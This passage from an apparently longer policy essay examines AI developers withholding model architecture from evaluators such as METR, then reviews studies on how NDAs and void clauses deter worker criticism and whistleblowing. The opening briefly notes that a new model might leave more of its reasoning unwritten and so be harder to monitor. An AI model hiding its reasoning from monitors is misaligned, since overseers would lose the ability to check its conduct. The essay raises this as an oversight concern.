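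The evaluator in this example knows about the design. If a developer withholds architecture from the evaluator as well as the public, the evaluator may never think to run the test. The right to dispute redactions does not help, because the evaluator cannot object to the removal of information it has never seen. It therefore matters whether Anthropic withholds architecture from METR entirely or only removes it from METR's reports.

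The developers' best reply is that a competitor could use a leaked architectural idea after hearing it described in a sentence, and no log would show a stolen file. Evaluators work with several developers, their staff may later join one of them, and their own security can fail. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

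This reply justifies keeping architectural details out of public reports, but it is a weaker reason to keep them from every evaluator. One or two people could study the design on the developer's premises and agree not to work for a competitor for a fixed period afterwards. OpenAI's protocols already include such cooling-off periods. The evaluator could then publish answers to a few questions agreed in advance, such as whether the new model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than the previous one did. A yes would reveal very little about how to build the model, but the public would learn that the model may be harder to monitor.

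## Do unenforceable clauses still silence people? What the studies found

People may obey a clause even if no court would enforce it, and one Google DeepMind employee suspected that the company's lifelong ban on criticism was meant to intimidate people in this way. It's hard to tell from the disputes at AI companies how often this happens, because people who keep quiet rarely explain why. The best evidence comes from studies of American workers in general.

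### Employer reviews before and after three state laws

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses changes in state law to estimate how much criticism NDAs suppress. After the #MeToo movement revealed that companies had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using them to conceal unlawful conduct at work, while still protecting trade secrets. California's law took effect in January 2019 and applied to existing agreements as well as new ones. New Jersey's law took effect in March 2019 and covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. Illinois's law took effect in January 2020. The New Jersey and Illinois laws did not apply to existing contracts.

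The researchers analysed about 3.65 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously give their employers one to five stars. The reviews dated from January 2015 to June 2021. The researchers could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries. The share ranged from 41 percent of workers in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. They then made three comparisons:

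1. They measured how ratings in the three states changed after the laws took effect.
2. They compared the change in industries where NDAs were very common with the change in industries where they were less common. The three states had also raised their minimum wages and passed other workplace rules, and this step removes any effect those had on all industries equally.
3. They compared the resulting gap with the same gap in other states, which removes nationwide changes in particular industries.

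Ratings in the three states fell most where NDAs were most common, as would be expected if NDAs had been suppressing complaints. In an industry with average NDA use, the average rating fell by about 5 percent, or 0.16 stars. One-star reviews became 16 percent more common, and mentions of harassment or bullying rose by 22 percent, though only about 2 percent of reviews mentioned either. Reviewers wrote roughly 8 percent more about their employers' drawbacks and no more about the advantages. Among people who posted more than one review, the same person's ratings fell by 11 percent, so the change did not come only from new, angrier reviewers. People who left poor ratings also hid their job titles less often, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

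The final version appeared in a scientific journal in 2026 with slightly larger effects. Ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, Sojourner's employer.

The 5 percent figure in the 2022 draft compares an average industry with a hypothetical one in which nobody has an NDA, and no industry in the data came close to that. Between construction and professional services, the two extremes, the estimated difference is only about 0.08 stars. The researchers also tested whether chance could explain their result by rerunning the analysis 500 times as if three randomly chosen states had passed the laws. About 5 percent of these trials gave a larger fall than the real one. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

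### What worse reviews show

A harsh review may be unfair, and the researchers could not see when the events it described had happened. Ratings might also have fallen because workplaces got worse. Sockin and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because a company that can't silence its workers has less reason to mistreat them. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, gives their view some support. It found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If this is right, people complained more while their jobs were getting better.

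Some of the results suggest that people's beliefs about the law mattered as well as the law itself. Many Illinois reviewers must have signed their contracts before 2020, so the new law did not apply to those contracts, yet ratings fell there too. The three laws freed people to discuss only unlawful conduct, but ratings also fell for career opportunities and work-life balance, where most complaints are about legal conduct. Perhaps people had heard that NDAs were weaker now and did not look into the details. The researchers attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effect to news coverage of NDAs. But something else may have lowered ratings in the same states and industries, such as the pandemic, which reached the United States within weeks of the Illinois law taking effect.

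Complaints to government agencies resemble whistleblowing more closely than reviews do. Federal law already protected workers who reported harassment to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or dangerous conditions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whatever they had signed. If such complaints rose when states narrowed NDAs, that would suggest unenforceable clauses had been keeping people quiet. Sexual harassment charges rose by an estimated 26 percent, and inspections prompted by safety complaints by 43 percent, but these are the weakest results in the study. The harassment data had no breakdown by industry, which ruled out the second comparison, and the rise among women was not statistically significant. The rise in safety inspections was not significant either, and it came about a year after the laws, when workers had new dangers to report because of the pandemic.

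Journalists also seem to have learned more after states weakened NDAs about misconduct. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies then appeared in the business press more often and that the articles became more negative. The increase came mainly from stories about legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and was concentrated among companies with many employees and high media visibility. Frontier developers are highly visible, so a similar law might noticeably affect reporting about them.

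It is hard to say whether NDAs affect AI researchers more or less than Glassdoor reviewers. An anonymous reviewer risks less than an engineer who gives an interview, although more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, mostly without success. An AI researcher who must use their own name may therefore need more reassurance. But researchers may also have better reasons for silence, because a warning about a model might reveal a trade secret in a way that a complaint about a rude manager doesn't. The study also can't separate the effects of confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, because companies often combine them.

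### Why people obey a void clause

The most direct evidence on unenforceable clauses concerns noncompetes. Prescott and Starr (2022), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe their noncompetes are enforceable even when they are not. The version published in 2024 adds that this is true even of clearly unenforceable ones. Employees who hold this belief probably pass up better jobs, and they think their employer is more likely to take legal action if they compete. In a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the labour force, workers in states that do not enforce noncompetes still often gave theirs as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer.

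Prescott and Starr then told employees in an experiment whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. But they still seemed to consider an unenforceable noncompete when deciding whether to take a new job. The experiment measured intentions, and people facing a real job offer might behave differently.

Accurate information may have failed to remove the effect for several reasons. Some employees may have doubted what the researchers told them. Others may have feared the cost of a lawsuit, even one they would win. Some may have felt they ought to keep a promise, or wanted a reputation for keeping promises, as Beth Barnes did after she left OpenAI.

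In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) observed real decisions by making about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short contracts. They randomly varied whether the contract included a noncompete, how noticeable it was and how long it lasted. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 30 to 57 percent. Many workers seemed not to know about their noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job ended, so much of a clause's effect may come when a company reminds people of it.

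Some employment lawyers already recommend such reminders. Sockin and colleagues quote one who advises companies to answer a bad review with "a strong letter" and a copy of the agreement, which may persuade the employee to take the review down. Some people remember without a letter. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who had interned at a large technology company, described on a podcast the racism she had experienced there. She then remembered her NDA and asked the host to remove the episode because she feared legal action. People who left OpenAI with equity at stake were less likely to forget what they had signed.

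These findings about noncompetes probably apply to NDAs, but not exactly. A worker who wants a better-paid job has a financial reason to find out whether a noncompete is valid. Someone who wants to criticise a former employer usually has no such reason and is less likely to pay for legal advice. Void clauses could therefore deter speech more than they deter job changes. However, a critic can often avoid being identified by speaking anonymously, which is difficult for someone who goes to work for a competitor.

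The law on noncompetes is also easier to explain than the law on confidentiality clauses. A lawyer can tell most Californian employees that the whole noncompete is void. Confidentiality clauses are usually valid for trade secrets but void for certain reports, so an engineer who gets accurate advice may still not know whether she can disclose a particular test result. The notices that SB 53 requires should correct some false beliefs. But if AI workers react as the employees in the experiment did, neither a notice nor Google's promise not to enforce its ban will help as much as deleting the clause.

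### Thirty people who reported anyway

Researchers can also learn what deters whistleblowers by studying people who came forward anyway. Beri and Baker (2026) did this in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They used interviews, news articles and academic sources to answer up to 58 questions about each case. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

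At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive. Ten appeared to hold a grudge, and eight had a financial motive, although only four had reported through a process that could have paid them a reward. Because whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble motives, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, but they still had to infer motives from published sources. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. At least 57 percent suffered retaliation.

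The researchers also recorded what might have held each person back:

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Concern about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of legal consequences seems less important here than social pressure or retaliation. But 13 cases are unclear, so it could have affected anywhere from 17 to 60 percent of the group. The category also covers much more than NDAs. For example, one of the 30 is Chelsea Manning, who leaked classified files to WikiLeaks and had much more to fear from prosecutors than from a breach of contract.

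More seriously, the sample contains nobody who stayed silent. In an invented example, 100 employees discover a danger and 60 of them fear their NDAs. Three of those 60 (5 percent) speak out, as do ten of the other 40 (25 percent). If the 60 had not been afraid and had spoken out at the same rate as the others, 15 of them would have done so instead of three. But a researcher who interviewed only the 13 whistleblowers would find that just three had worried about an NDA, and might wrongly conclude that NDAs hardly matter.

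Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias. They looked for information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing but said nothing, and found too little to publish separately. Their sample also favours famous cases. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, as one would expect from lists of well-known names.

They recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous reports and advise people unsure whether they have grounds to report. These proposals are sensible, and the advice service could especially help someone with a confusing NDA. But the thirty people studied came forward without such an office, so we can't tell from their cases how many more would have come forward with one. To support rewards, the researchers also rely on separate experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report.

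### The missing comparison at AI companies

The studies of reviews and noncompetes suggest that restrictive clauses change what some workers say and do, and that making a clause void removes only part of its effect. They can't show how many warnings about AI have gone unspoken. No study appears to have compared AI staff who have signed such clauses with similar staff who have not.

AI researchers may not react like the average worker. Their pay and job prospects could make them bolder, but Beri and Baker point out that the industry is relatively tight-knit, so a whistleblower could face serious social consequences.

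Recent changes at two companies might allow a comparison. Google dropped its lifelong ban for new recruits but not for existing British staff, so a researcher could compare what the two groups say in public after leaving, though it will be years before enough of the recruits have left. OpenAI released many former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, so someone could count their public criticisms before and after. But the dispute itself gave them more to criticise and made journalists keener to call them.

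A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could describe the same alarming test result to staff at several AI companies, give a randomly chosen half a plain explanation of what the law protects, and ask everyone whom they would tell. Respondents would only be predicting what they would do, and some people might refuse to take part because of their NDAs, as many data workers may have done when Equidem approached them.
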